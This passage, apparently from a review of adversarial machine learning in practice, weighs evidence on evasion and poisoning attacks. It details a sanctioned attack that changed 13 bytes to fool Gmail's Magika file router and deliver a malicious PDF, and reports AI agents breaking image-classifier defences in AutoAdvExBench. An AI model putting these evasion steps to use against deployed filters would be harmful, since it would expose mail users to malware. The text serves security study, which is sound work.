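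Their argument fits email filters badly in one respect, because *p* is not small. Spammers send a large share of all mail, and many of them try to evade filters. But the conclusion may still hold, because a model trained to resist small changes would give little protection against someone who rewrites the whole message.

Raff and colleagues' rating of poisoning is harder to defend. They call black-box poisoning "unrealistic" for the average company, put its probability near zero, and say they found no examples. But Hotmail, Gmail and Taobao have all faced something close to it. Raff and colleagues missed such cases partly because they started mainly from MITRE's catalogue and left out attacks that relied only on human effort. Their rating may suit a company that trains on its own records, but it doesn't suit one that trains on clicks and votes from strangers.

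The recommended alternatives to robust models are to make access harder, for example by requiring a credit card, to retrain regularly so that attacks go out of date, and to have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. If people check 1,000 random inputs and find no attacks, then attacks probably make up less than 0.3% of all inputs, provided the checkers can recognise them.

### Thirteen bytes past Gmail's file checker

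A gradient attack on Gmail is the best evidence that such attacks can work outside laboratories. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test carried out with Google's permission. Gmail used a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and route it to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika mistook a PDF for something else, the file could go to a scanner not designed to find malware in PDFs.

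Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail used the same ones, so the researchers had white-box access. They restricted the attack to bytes that could change without breaking the file, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misclassify files about 90% of the time across seven common file types. They then sent a malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it.

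This last step required more than computing a gradient. The researchers picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, altered it to evade older file-type checks, and removed the ".pdf" ending, because that ending would have sent the file to the right scanner anyway. A recipient might then have trouble opening the file, though it opened normally on one version of Linux. The demonstration shows that the attack can work from start to finish, but it does not measure how often the attack would succeed.

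Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes only as a rough measure of difficulty. A file is malicious if it does something malicious, however many bytes the attacker has changed, so the image attack's size limit has no real equivalent here. The attack also fits the gain-minus-cost formula, because fooling the router was much easier than hiding malware from a specialised scanner.

Google responded by making Magika more robust. Keeping the weights secret was not enough, because an attack computed on one similar model still transferred 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, and attackers could do better by training several models. Under the defence Google adopted, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. A more robust model was therefore worthwhile in this case, though the goal was only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system.

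The test does not show that criminals use gradients, and Nasr and colleagues themselves say very few cases are known. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it adds little independent support.

The altered logos show that criminals do attack image classifiers in practice. But the phishers made large, visible changes and relied on victims to accept a blurry logo, so they did not need the precision of the classic attack.

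### Attacks that nobody reports or notices

Public records cannot rule out the possibility that gradient attacks are common and companies keep quiet about them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 AI vendors, but the database relies on reports from journalists, users and researchers. It also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation, so the 320 entries are not a count of attacks.

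Anonymous surveys avoid some of this secrecy. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) gave the first estimate of incidents that never reached the media, and concluded that they occur, but less often than ordinary security incidents. Grosse and colleagues say the survey recorded real cases of both poisoning and evasion. Companies seem to hide some attacks, but this does not show that the hidden ones are more sophisticated.

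Court cases are better evidence of attackers' methods, because the attackers do not choose what to reveal. Wang's notes, Smith's messages and the testimony of Coscia's programmer all describe simple methods. But these three men were caught, and court records may omit more careful attackers.

The objection that a subtle attack may go unnoticed is harder to answer. The 100 phishing pages all came from cases where the detector had low confidence. A page that it accepted with high confidence would never have reached the analysts, so the sample leaves out the most successful attacks of every kind. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable an attack would be, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were useless for analysis.

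An attack is more likely to stay hidden when its victims don't notice the harm. People complain about spam in their inbox, and a stolen password eventually causes trouble for somebody, but shoppers are unlikely to notice a product that appears slightly too high on thousands of lists. If gradient attacks are going undetected anywhere, it is more likely to be in recommenders than in email filters. But small, crude attacks are also more likely to go undetected in recommenders, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that attackers are using gradients.

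### Cheap probing by AI agents

AI agents could change which attacks are worth the cost. Apruzzese and colleagues report that Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable pattern, rather than the optimisation behind an adversarial example. Agents are getting better at this kind of programming.

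*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences for image classifiers. The agents were given each defence's description and code and asked for altered images that would defeat it. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences written as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research projects. The best agent on the real projects broke 21%.

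Those results date from March 2025, and current models are far more capable, so the low figures are no longer very reassuring. In the phishing-page example, an agent that cut the programming cost from $500 to $50 would raise the gradient attack's expected profit from −$50 to $400, well above the $130 from blurring a logo.

However, the test gave the agents the target's code, which few attackers of deployed systems have. Agents also don't reduce some of the other obstacles. A spoofer still needs capital and risks prison, and an agent can learn nothing from a company that allows no queries.

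Agents make simple attacks easier too. An agent could try hundreds of versions of a phishing email without computing a gradient, as the fourth team in the contest apparently did with its automated submissions. The lockout that Evtimov and colleagues propose is meant to catch the many failed attempts this produces. An attacker could avoid the lockout by spreading the attempts over many accounts, so the price of a convincing account may come to matter more than that of the programming.
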